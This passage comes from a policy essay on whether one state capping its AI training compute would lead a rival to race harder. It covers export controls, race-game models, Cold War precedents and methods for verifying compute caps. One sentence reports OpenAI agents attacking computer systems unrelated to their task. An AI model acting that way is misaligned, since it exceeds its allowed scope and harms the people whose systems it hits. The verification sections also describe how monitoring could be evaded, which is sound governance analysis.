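Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

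A rule about renting computing power may work quite well against large operators. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The rule may do less to stop smugglers, who were already breaking the law. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the Singapore company Megaspeed, which rented computing power to Chinese firms and which American investigators suspect of also diverting chips to China. The rule would cover the renting but not the suspected diversion.

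Export rules also leave a large gap because they are poorly suited to chips that never leave the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

If the United States closed all these routes, the result would resemble Rhodium Group's strict scenario, in which the gap widens from 6x to 12x. At sixfold annual growth, this adds less than five months to the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology commentator's newsletter, suggests a similar effect, with the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. A country that plans to cap its own training has good reason to want those extra months, but getting them would anger the state whose cooperation it eventually needs.

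### Better algorithms and copied models

Export controls do not stop ideas from spreading, because developers publish methods, employees change jobs, and a rival can often guess how a competitor's model works from what it does. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This is the price of running models, so it can't be used directly in the formula for training. But it means that a rival that reaches A's old level a year late can run its model far more cheaply than A could at first.

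A cap in the leading country might slow this progress for everyone, at least if it covers experiments as well as final runs. Chinese developers would then have fewer American discoveries to copy. If the annual gain in efficiency fell from threefold to twofold, a rival that doubled its hardware every year would grow its effective compute fourfold a year instead of sixfold, and would take 17 months instead of 13 to close a 7x gap.

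Distillation is a more direct shortcut. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of learning how to produce them. Anthropic urges the US government to disrupt Chinese distillation of American models and to tighten controls on compute. It has an obvious commercial interest in both, but Parrack, who works at a research organisation, is at least as worried and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can distil models, steal their files or copy the secrets behind them.

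Theft is the worst case for the formula because a rival that steals a trained model's files can skip the training. The compute gap then causes no delay, though the rival still needs chips to run the model. Parrack argues that pacing would give American companies time to improve their security, which is not on course to withstand a determined state.

However, copying can only take B as far as A has gone. If A has trained a model at 10²⁶ FLOP and stops there, B may reach that level cheaply by distilling it, but B has no 10²⁷ FLOP model to learn from or steal. B would have to pay for the larger run, including all the experiments that A would otherwise have done first. The cap would therefore buy less time than the formula suggests before B matches A, but perhaps rather more before B trains anything larger.

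## Would a rival invest more because another state holds back?

The eight-month estimate assumed that B would carry on as before once A stopped, but B might speed up or slow down. Suppose B already plans to grow from 2 units of compute to 10 over two years. If A's cap prompts B to reach 10 in one year, that is counter-investment in the strict sense. If B takes the full two years, it hasn't reacted to the cap, but the largest system still reaches 10 units and A has only gained time. A gains more than that only if B slows down.

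Each response is plausible. A's cap makes it easier for B to take the lead, and it may free chips and engineers that A's companies would have used. But B would have fewer discoveries to copy, and its companies could no longer argue that they must keep up with A.

### A small game

Suppose states A and B each choose once between pushing on and holding back. If only one pushes on, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both push on, each gets 5. If both hold back, each gets 4, slightly less because both get better models later. In a catastrophe, each state loses 100, whoever causes it. These numbers are illustrative.

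If A holds back, B gets 4 by doing the same. If B pushes on alone and the risk of catastrophe is p, it gets

10 − 100p,

which is more than 4 only if p is below 6%.

Suppose the risk is 2% if one state pushes on and 3% if both do. If A holds back, B gets 8 by pushing on and 4 by holding back. If A pushes on, B gets 2 by pushing on and −2 by holding back. B therefore does better by pushing on whatever A does. The same is true for A, so both push on and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

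With risks of 10% and 12%, pushing on alone is worth 0 to B, so B would rather match A's restraint. But if A races, B gets −7 by racing too and −10 by staying out. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and which one results depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, B should hold back if it thinks A is more than 43% likely to do the same. A could remove B's doubt by openly adopting a cap. If A has misjudged B and B races anyway, A is only 3 points worse off than if it had raced.

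The table adds two more combinations of risks.

| Risk if one pushes on | Risk if both do | B's best choice if A pushes on | B's best choice if A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | Push on | Push on |
| 10% | 12% | Push on | Hold back |
| 3% | 10% | Hold back | Push on |
| 10% | 16% | Hold back | Hold back |

A's restraint leads B to push on only when the risks are something like 3% and 10%. At those levels, a race between the two states is so dangerous that B stays out, but A's cap makes it safe enough for B to enter. That doesn't look like the present situation, because China is not staying out.

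However, the game leaves out how hard B races. A state that is already racing may try harder once it has a chance of taking the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on economists' older models of patent races. In one of these models, by Harris and Vickers (1987), firms try hardest when they are nearly level. A cap that narrows the gap could therefore raise B's spending even if B was going to race anyway.

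The two states may also disagree about the risk. If A estimates the two risks at 10% and 12% but B estimates them at 2% and 3%, B will race. A can foresee this, so it will prefer to race as well. A will keep its cap while B races only if it thinks that joining the race would raise the risk by more than five percentage points.

### Models of AI races

The earlier formula about leads and enmity comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which also suggests that a leader can be too careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's assumptions. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses only its level of safety, from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, which lowers its score, and the team with the highest score wins. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 minus the enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

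Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. According to the formula, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it chose 1 instead, the laggard could win by choosing just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.6 to the laggard, compared with 0.5 for losing safely, so it would take the risk. The leader's extra caution would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

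The laggard is reacting to restraint, but it cuts corners instead of buying chips because capability is fixed. The result also depends on a disaster being no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. If a disaster were worth −1, the dash would be worth only 0.2 and the laggard would not change its behavior.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing, and racing carries a 15% risk of one, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Besides the "Subversion" case, in which only the laggard races, they find three outcomes. Both states pause if both fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if neither fears it much. In between, both would prefer a joint pause but each worries that the other will cheat, as in the small game with risks of 10% and 12%. If the risk in the small game were 15%, B would push on alone only if it thought a catastrophe was less than four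 times as bad as leading is good.

Their "pause" means taking the greatest possible care, which is not quite the same as capping compute. A state far enough ahead can take that much care and still win. They also argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and polls of Americans. We can learn little from it about how Chinese leaders see the danger, and the laggard's view matters a great deal in this model.

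*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which both sides race however large the catastrophe is, because it would hit both equally and so cancels out of the comparison. The catastrophe also cancels out in the small game if A races and B's joining adds nothing to the risk. B then faces the same expected loss either way, so it may as well race. But if A holds back, there is a risk only if B races, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. The bleaker result therefore seems to hold only if someone is certain to build the system.

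*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that supports the more hopeful view. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rivals that divide their spending between safety and performance. If the rivals are alike, raising the price of compute for both makes the race less dangerous when performance grows faster with spending than safety does, and more dangerous otherwise.

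These models do not show which case the world is in. A government that fears losing enough may accept a great deal of risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the small game, if the value of leading doubled to 20, B would push on alone at any risk below 16%.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1969

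In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet government soon set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed them. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

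The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can sign a ban and then greatly expand the forbidden work, and that others may not find out for many years. But it doesn't show that the Soviet Union invested more because the United States had stopped. The programme dated from the 1920s. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, scientists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible and that the country was falling behind in the field.

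Many Soviet officials also didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the renunciation was a trick. If so, they were competing with an American programme that no longer existed. Better evidence that the United States had stopped might have weakened the case for expansion, though the military might well have found another reason to expand.

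The United States also gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and its generals did not rely on biological ones. It could keep to the agreement even after it learned that the Soviet Union had cheated. A country that had capped its own AI would find it much harder to keep the cap while a rival pulled ahead.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, having just finished a long series of tests. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in the autumn, so the halt collapsed without either country having to speed up its testing.

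From November 1958, all three countries stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. They had no binding agreement and no inspectors on each other's territory, but the pause lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a new series of tests that it had prepared during the moratorium. It carried out 59 by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test, and in 1962 there were 178 tests worldwide, more than in any other year.

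The moratorium shows that even Cold War rivals can match each other's restraint, at least when each can see most of what the other is doing. It also shows how quickly a state can make up for lost time if it prepares during the pause. It is weaker evidence about the effects of restraint, because Khrushchev resumed testing during the Berlin crisis and had other reasons to want a show of strength.

The moratorium covered only tests, and the United States kept building bombs. Its stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,200 at the end of 1961. A cap that covered only training would similarly leave both sides free to buy chips, so either could be ready for a much larger run when the cap ended.

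### The argument over pacing without China

Before Amodei proposed legislation in November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

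Under Amodei's plan, American companies should slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, he argues, those projects would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and perhaps let China dominate democracies militarily. Shultz (2026) quotes this limit in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* and objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

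Amodei's argument requires only that China carry on as planned, not that it speed up. He wants to use the lead over China for safety work, and suggests that an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the danger, but the lead is now perhaps eight months. On the earlier estimate, closing off China's access to American chips would add less than five months, for a total of about 13, which is barely enough for one extra year of safety work.

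This helps to explain why Amodei asks for pacing and export controls together. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the essay's prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Rhodium Group also links the two, arguing that if AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk pacing itself only if China is slowed down in parallel. That follows if China would push on regardless, but not if its leaders would rather match American restraint, as B would with risks of 10% and 12%.

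Some critics think even this limited slowdown is too generous to China. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the proposed tests and controls would hold back American developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that China already leads in such models. President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

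Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but points out that Beijing might see a very large American lead as a "closing window" and act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before it was too late. If that is right, the measures that make an American cap feasible could also make a conflict more likely.

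### Denial is not the same as restraint

A state can cap its own training (restraint) or stop its rival from buying chips (denial). The rival may react quite differently to each, but people arguing about China often confuse the two.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and others in the industry argue that tighter export controls would push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but controls could plausibly push China this way, because the money that Chinese companies spend on Chinese chips helps the chipmakers improve.

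In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the compute gap in 2030 is 5x whether the United States sells access and Chinese production grows slowly, or it denies access and Chinese production grows quickly. So even if strict controls caused all of the faster growth, the United States would have the same lead in 2030 as if it had sold access, and a larger one in 2027. The controls probably wouldn't be the only cause, since Beijing is already giving up some American chips to encourage its own industry.

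A reaction to restraint is much harder to observe, because no state has yet capped its own training compute. Roussel and colleagues mention one supposed example, taken from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, but it gets the order of events wrong. In that account, Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced the company's $53 billion roadmap shortly after thousands of people signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba had in fact announced the investment in February 2025, and Wu presented the roadmap that September. The company was carrying out an existing plan, and the statement had not led anyone to hold back.

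China's reaction to Amodei's September essay doesn't settle this question either, because the essay proposed both restraint and restricting China's access to compute. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ..." (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society made a similar point more neutrally, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

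These are mostly objections to denial. The foreign ministry's reply was vaguer. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not promise to match an American slowdown or threaten to take advantage of one.

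Other official statements suggest that China's leaders do take the risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. At a summit in Washington in late September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel would make accidents easier to discuss, but it doesn't commit either country to training smaller models. A government can also want both firm control over AI at home and the most powerful models.

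China might refuse to match a cap even if it shared Amodei's fears. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of slowing China's AI development to get a mutual deal. In the small game, joint restraint was worth 4 to each state. If a joint cap froze A's lead and was worth only 1 to B, B would push on alone at any risk below 9%, rather than below 6%.

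## Could monitoring reveal the rival's investment in time?

Even if B would rather match A's restraint than race, A has to know whether B is really holding back, and has to find out early enough to react. Arms controllers measure this with the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs from the first forbidden step to a finished weapon or, here, a finished forbidden model. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, wanted Iran to need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. Monitoring is fast enough if

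detection time + response time < breakout time.

A slow monitoring method may therefore be good enough if the violation is also slow, but even a very fast method may fail if the violation takes only a few hours.

### Seeing aerosols

Scientists already monitor the stratosphere in several ways. Balloons carry instruments that draw in air and count the particles as they pass through a laser beam. Lidar sends out laser pulses, and the time the scattered light takes to return gives the height of the particles. Some satellites measure how much sunlight the particles block when the Sun rises or sets behind the edge of the atmosphere.

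After a few years without a large eruption, stratospheric aerosols contain roughly 0.1 to 0.2 million tonnes of sulphur. The mild scheme would add at most 0.035 million tonnes in its first year. Small eruptions and smoke from big wildfires can cause changes of that size, so it might take a year or more to tell from global averages alone whether the scheme was under way.

The aircraft would probably be the first sign of the programme. In Smith and Wagner's plan each flight carries about 25 tonnes of sulphur, so the mild scheme would need 1,400 flights in its first year, or about four a day, at a height where very few other aircraft fly. The operators would also have to test their new aircraft beforehand. Once other governments knew where to look, they could send a research aircraft to sample a plume.

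Releases too small to affect the climate can go unnoticed. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and outsiders learned of it only when the company talked about it. Secrecy is much less plausible in the role-playing exercise described earlier, in which nine countries covertly cool the planet by 0.1 W/m² for three years. They would need some 5,700 flights and about 0.14 million tonnes of sulphur a year, which would roughly double the normal amount in the stratosphere.

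### Seeing methane

Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so satellites can measure it in sunlight reflected by the ground. The European satellite Sentinel-5P covers most of the world every day and can detect single plumes of roughly ten tonnes an hour or more. Satellites with a narrower view, such as those of the Canadian company GHGSat, can find leaks about a hundred times smaller if operators point them at the right place.

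Russia would need to release 120 million tonnes of methane a year, or 13,700 tonnes an hour. Every day and a half, it would release about as much as the Nord Stream pipelines did in total after explosions wrecked them in September 2022, which was about 465,000 tonnes. Even if Russia spread the leak evenly over 1,000 sites, each would emit almost 14 tonnes an hour, and Sentinel-5P would have a fair chance of detecting them on a clear day.

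These satellites need sunlight, so they can observe little of the Arctic gas fields in midwinter. Clouds and snow also interfere with their measurements. But laboratories also measure methane in air samples from all over the world. Russia's gas would add about 42 ppb to the global average in a year, more than twice the largest annual rise on record, so the laboratories would detect it within a few months regardless of the weather in Siberia.

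Proving why the gas is escaping is harder. Pipelines leak, compressors fail and saboteurs attack both, so a government could deny that it meant to warm the planet. But a leak small enough to pass as an accident would offset little of the cooling. If Russia doubled its present leakage from 1.4% of output to 2.8%, it would release an extra 6.7 million tonnes and cancel less than 6% of the first year's cooling.

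De Bolle and Kolemen are right that a country could open the valves with virtually no warning, but the warming takes time to build up. After a week, Russia would have released 2% of the year's gas. If other governments needed a month to confirm what was happening and two more to respond, about a quarter of the year's gas would be in the air by then. Climate monitoring could therefore reveal the release in time, provided that governments have a useful response.

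### How long does a forbidden training run take?

A training run can be much faster. The table shows how long a run takes on different numbers of H100s if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum, which allows for the usual losses.

| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
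| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A state that already has 100,000 chips in one place could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a working day. Annual or monthly inspections would be too infrequent to stop this, and even an immediate alarm would leave little time to respond. The same state would need a month to break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

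A strict cap is much harder to monitor than a loose one, because B needs fewer unmonitored chips to break out before A can respond. Suppose that A needs 30 days to detect a violation and 60 to respond. By the formula, the breakout will take longer than those 90 days only if B has fewer than about 320 unmonitored chips for a cap of 10²⁴, 3,200 for 10²⁵ and 32,000 for 10²⁶.

These times assume that B already has the chips. If B must first buy them and build a data centre, breakout takes at least a year longer, and A has many more chances to notice. So it matters a great deal which stage A can observe.

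### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so new chips should be fairly easy to follow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

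Inspectors could record every new chip as it leaves the factory, follow it to a data centre and check from time to time that it is still there. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of the chips' owners and locations in less than a year. Governments would need access to the factories, including those in China, and to the companies' sales records.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Suppose a rival has the equivalent of ten million H100s, as China plans to have by 2030, and inspectors find 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Finding 99% would be an excellent result, given that smugglers have already brought perhaps a million H100s' worth of chips into China.

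Chips could also report their location. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds must come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can put it into another device at the expected location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could withstand a determined state, and they estimate that secure versions are at least two years away. A separate tamper-proof module fitted next to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

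### Data centres and their electricity

A hundred thousand H100s need about 140 megawatts, including cooling. A site that size usually takes a year or more to build and has large buildings, a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph without anyone's permission. If B responded to a cap by openly building huge new data centres, A would almost certainly know about them well before B could use them.

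Many small sites would be much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide can supply more than 10 megawatts, and over 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI. A navy could even power a small site from a ship's reactor.

Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could train one model together if the developer could cope with the slower links between them. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a dispersed run costs 30% more than one at a single site, which a determined state could easily afford. If it also took 30% longer, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 38 days instead of 29. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips, and that searching for secret buildings would work well only if the worrying sites had more than about 50,000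 chips.

Electricity records can help check a list of declared sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest comparing a state's declarations with information about its power grid. A large load with no declared data centre nearby would need an explanation. But states do not like to reveal how their grids work, because an enemy could use the information in a war. Total power use also gives very little information about what a data centre's chips are computing.

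To learn more, inspectors have to go inside the data centres. They can count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. This needs no new technology, and the United States and Russia allowed similar inspections under their nuclear arms treaties. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin at once if governments agreed. No country now lets a rival's inspectors do this in its AI data centres.

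### What are the declared chips doing?

A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one, and many chips can do both. Harack and colleagues therefore judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

They propose that the hardware produce a cryptographic commitment for each piece of work. This is a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the data but won't match them if the owner changes them afterwards. Later, the owner sends the data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected. The computers there check that the data match the commitment, test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result. A can then learn that B trained a permitted model without getting a copy of it.

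The commitments could come from security features already built into some AI chips, including the H100. However, Nvidia did not design the H100's security features to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a state has plenty of time to attack chips in its own building. The alternative is to put new devices into the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these devices within several months, whereas new features on the chips themselves would take several years to spread. The cost of using the network devices on a large scale is still unknown.

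Their finding rests on deliberately cautious assumptions: that dispersed training would work almost as well as training at one site, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty would cover this work too. An agreement that left out military computing would be easier to verify, but it would leave B an obvious place to train a forbidden model.

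Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler method, similar to financial accounting. A data centre records what each chip does, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to check that the results match. If the records account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links, but an external link that can carry text to customers and is too slow for the corrections that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the software.

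#### Reading the power supply

Another way to protect secrets is to measure the electric current that each chip draws. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even detailed power measurements could not reliably show what kind of work a data centre was doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a more promising result for the easier task of detecting when the current differs from a reference recording of the declared work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, with a median delay of three seconds.

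It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips in a data centre caused one that often, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They would need a way to ignore single alarms and look for patterns across many chips. A worse weakness is that the method can fail without any sign if the reference recording is corrupt, so somebody has to make sure that the chip was doing the declared work when the recording was made.

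Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a different check, in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves mathematically that this model produced a given answer. A customer or inspector can then detect a substitute. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help check pacing rules. They could support a claim that certain chips were serving customers with an approved model, but they would not show how the company was using chips for which it offered no proof.

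#### Auditing the companies

The audits that Larsen and Dean proposed in November are less technically ambitious. Every AI company would log all its work, recording the chip-hours, user, chip type, and details of the model and data. It would then sort the work into categories such as serving customers, safety research and capabilities research, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them.

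Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as having no effect on capabilities. Larger projects would be more likely to be selected. If a tenth of the computing power in this category were really going to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If it were a hundredth, the chance would be only 26%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description, and Larsen and Dean admit that the two kinds of research are hard to distinguish.

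They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that a company would use somebody else's chips or falsely label its research. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure.

If the error is 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a limit of 15% might be using 21%. This would weaken the slowdown but not destroy it. The same error matters much more for a cap on single training runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days.

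The proposal is also aimed at companies whose government wants them to comply. An auditor in California can't check a laboratory in Hangzhou unless the Chinese government agrees. American companies could still start first. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs something like these audits, because without them a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is checking.

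#### How soon could this be ready?

Experts disagree widely about what it would take to develop hardware that rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". This is probably partly because experts have different opponents in mind. A device that catches a dishonest company may not stop an intelligence agency that can spend a billion dollars on defeating it.

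If governments wanted to halt training now, they would have to use cruder methods. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that they would shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Checking that a building is using no electricity is much easier than checking what its chips are computing. But a shutdown would also stop the permitted uses of AI, and few governments would accept that merely because the monitoring equipment wasn't ready.

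### Hidden and dispersed clusters

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is meant to leave few chips unmonitored. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, together outside a monitored site. It would also require approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban larger ones. Sixteen H100s could pass the lower limit in 18 days but would need five years to reach the upper one.

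Monitoring is difficult because many small clusters could work together over the internet. The draft treaty already forbade this, but an inspector who found one small cluster could not easily tell that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports on a simulation of such networks and suggests a second limit, on the memory attached to the chips. Anyone with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register.

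According to the simulation, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and force the violator to use five times as many clusters. As a rough illustration, 100,000 H100s would make 6,250 clusters of 16, and five times that is over 31,000. If each site had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being exposed, for instance by a technician, the chance of at least one being exposed would rise from 46% to 96%.

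MIRI may be too confident in concluding that a violator would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret. The simulation extrapolates from small published experiments to networks much larger than anyone has tried, and a rich state could easily afford double the cost. People also keep secrets better when they fear their government, as tens of thousands of people did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

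Still, a state would have to collect the chips before it could hide them. If inspectors tracked new chips from the factory and had found most of the existing ones, a violator would struggle to get 100,000 unnoticed. A violator that had set chips aside before the agreement began would be much harder to catch.

### What counting chips misses

These calculations don't include the roughly threefold yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart estimate that, because of this gain, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later.

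This makes the five-year breakout time for 16 H100s misleading. If the violator waited a year and a half, better algorithms would cut the computation needed for an equally capable model to less than a fifth of what it is now. The violator could then train the model in about 11 months, so the whole project would take two and a half years instead of five. To keep pace, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall every year, until monitoring covered equipment that many ordinary businesses own.

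Counting FLOP in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, also misses what happens afterwards. In post-training, developers give the model tasks and reinforce what works. This can add dangerous skills with much less computation than pre-training, and it may be hard to distinguish from serving customers using a sensor, because the model spends much of the time producing answers. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's study, suggests chips that can only run finished models. Some existing chips specialise in this, but a determined state might still manage to train with them, so manufacturers would have to design new chips that make training impractical.

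Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. For a model with 200 billion parameters, a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in two hours at the speed assumed here. If running an existing model this way is the dangerous step, a cap on training would not prevent it, and there may be no breakout time.

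Better algorithms would also make a broken agreement more dangerous the longer it had lasted. Lifland warns that if a rule delays only training runs, researchers will keep improving their methods and the unused improvements will pile up. After two years of progress at the present rate, a model that would have taken 29 days to train would take about three. A monitoring system with a month to spare at the start would then be too slow. Audits that also covered experiments could slow this progress, because researchers usually need a lot of chips to test an idea.

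## Could a binding agreement keep a compute cap from being undone?

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals. A binding agreement could settle in advance what each state gives up and what happens to a state that cheats. Governments have discussed rules for geoengineering for decades, so those discussions are a natural place to look for a precedent.

### The climate record

De Bolle and Kolemen see three ways forward if a country responds to mild geoengineering by releasing methane. Countries could reach a global agreement, or those doing the cooling could use force or escalate by injecting more aerosols. Both authors doubt that a global agreement is achievable. The record supports their doubt, though partly because governments have hardly tried to reach one.

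The closest thing to a binding rule is the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) of 1977, which followed American attempts to flood enemy supply routes by seeding clouds during the Vietnam War. It forbids the hostile use of techniques that change the environment if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Russia and the United States are both parties. But ENMOD doesn't restrict peaceful uses, and a government that cooled the planet to protect its people would call that peaceful. Russia could say the same about its methane, arguing that it would only return the climate to its earlier state. Anyone who disagreed could complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia could veto any action there.

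Later efforts have been weaker or narrower. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, except for small studies, until there was enough science to justify it and some form of control. The decision isn't binding, and the United States never joined the convention. In 2013 the members of the London Protocol, which regulates dumping at sea, adopted a binding amendment on marine geoengineering, which wouldn't apply to aircraft in the stratosphere. Two-thirds of the members have to accept the amendment before it takes effect, and ten years later only a handful had.

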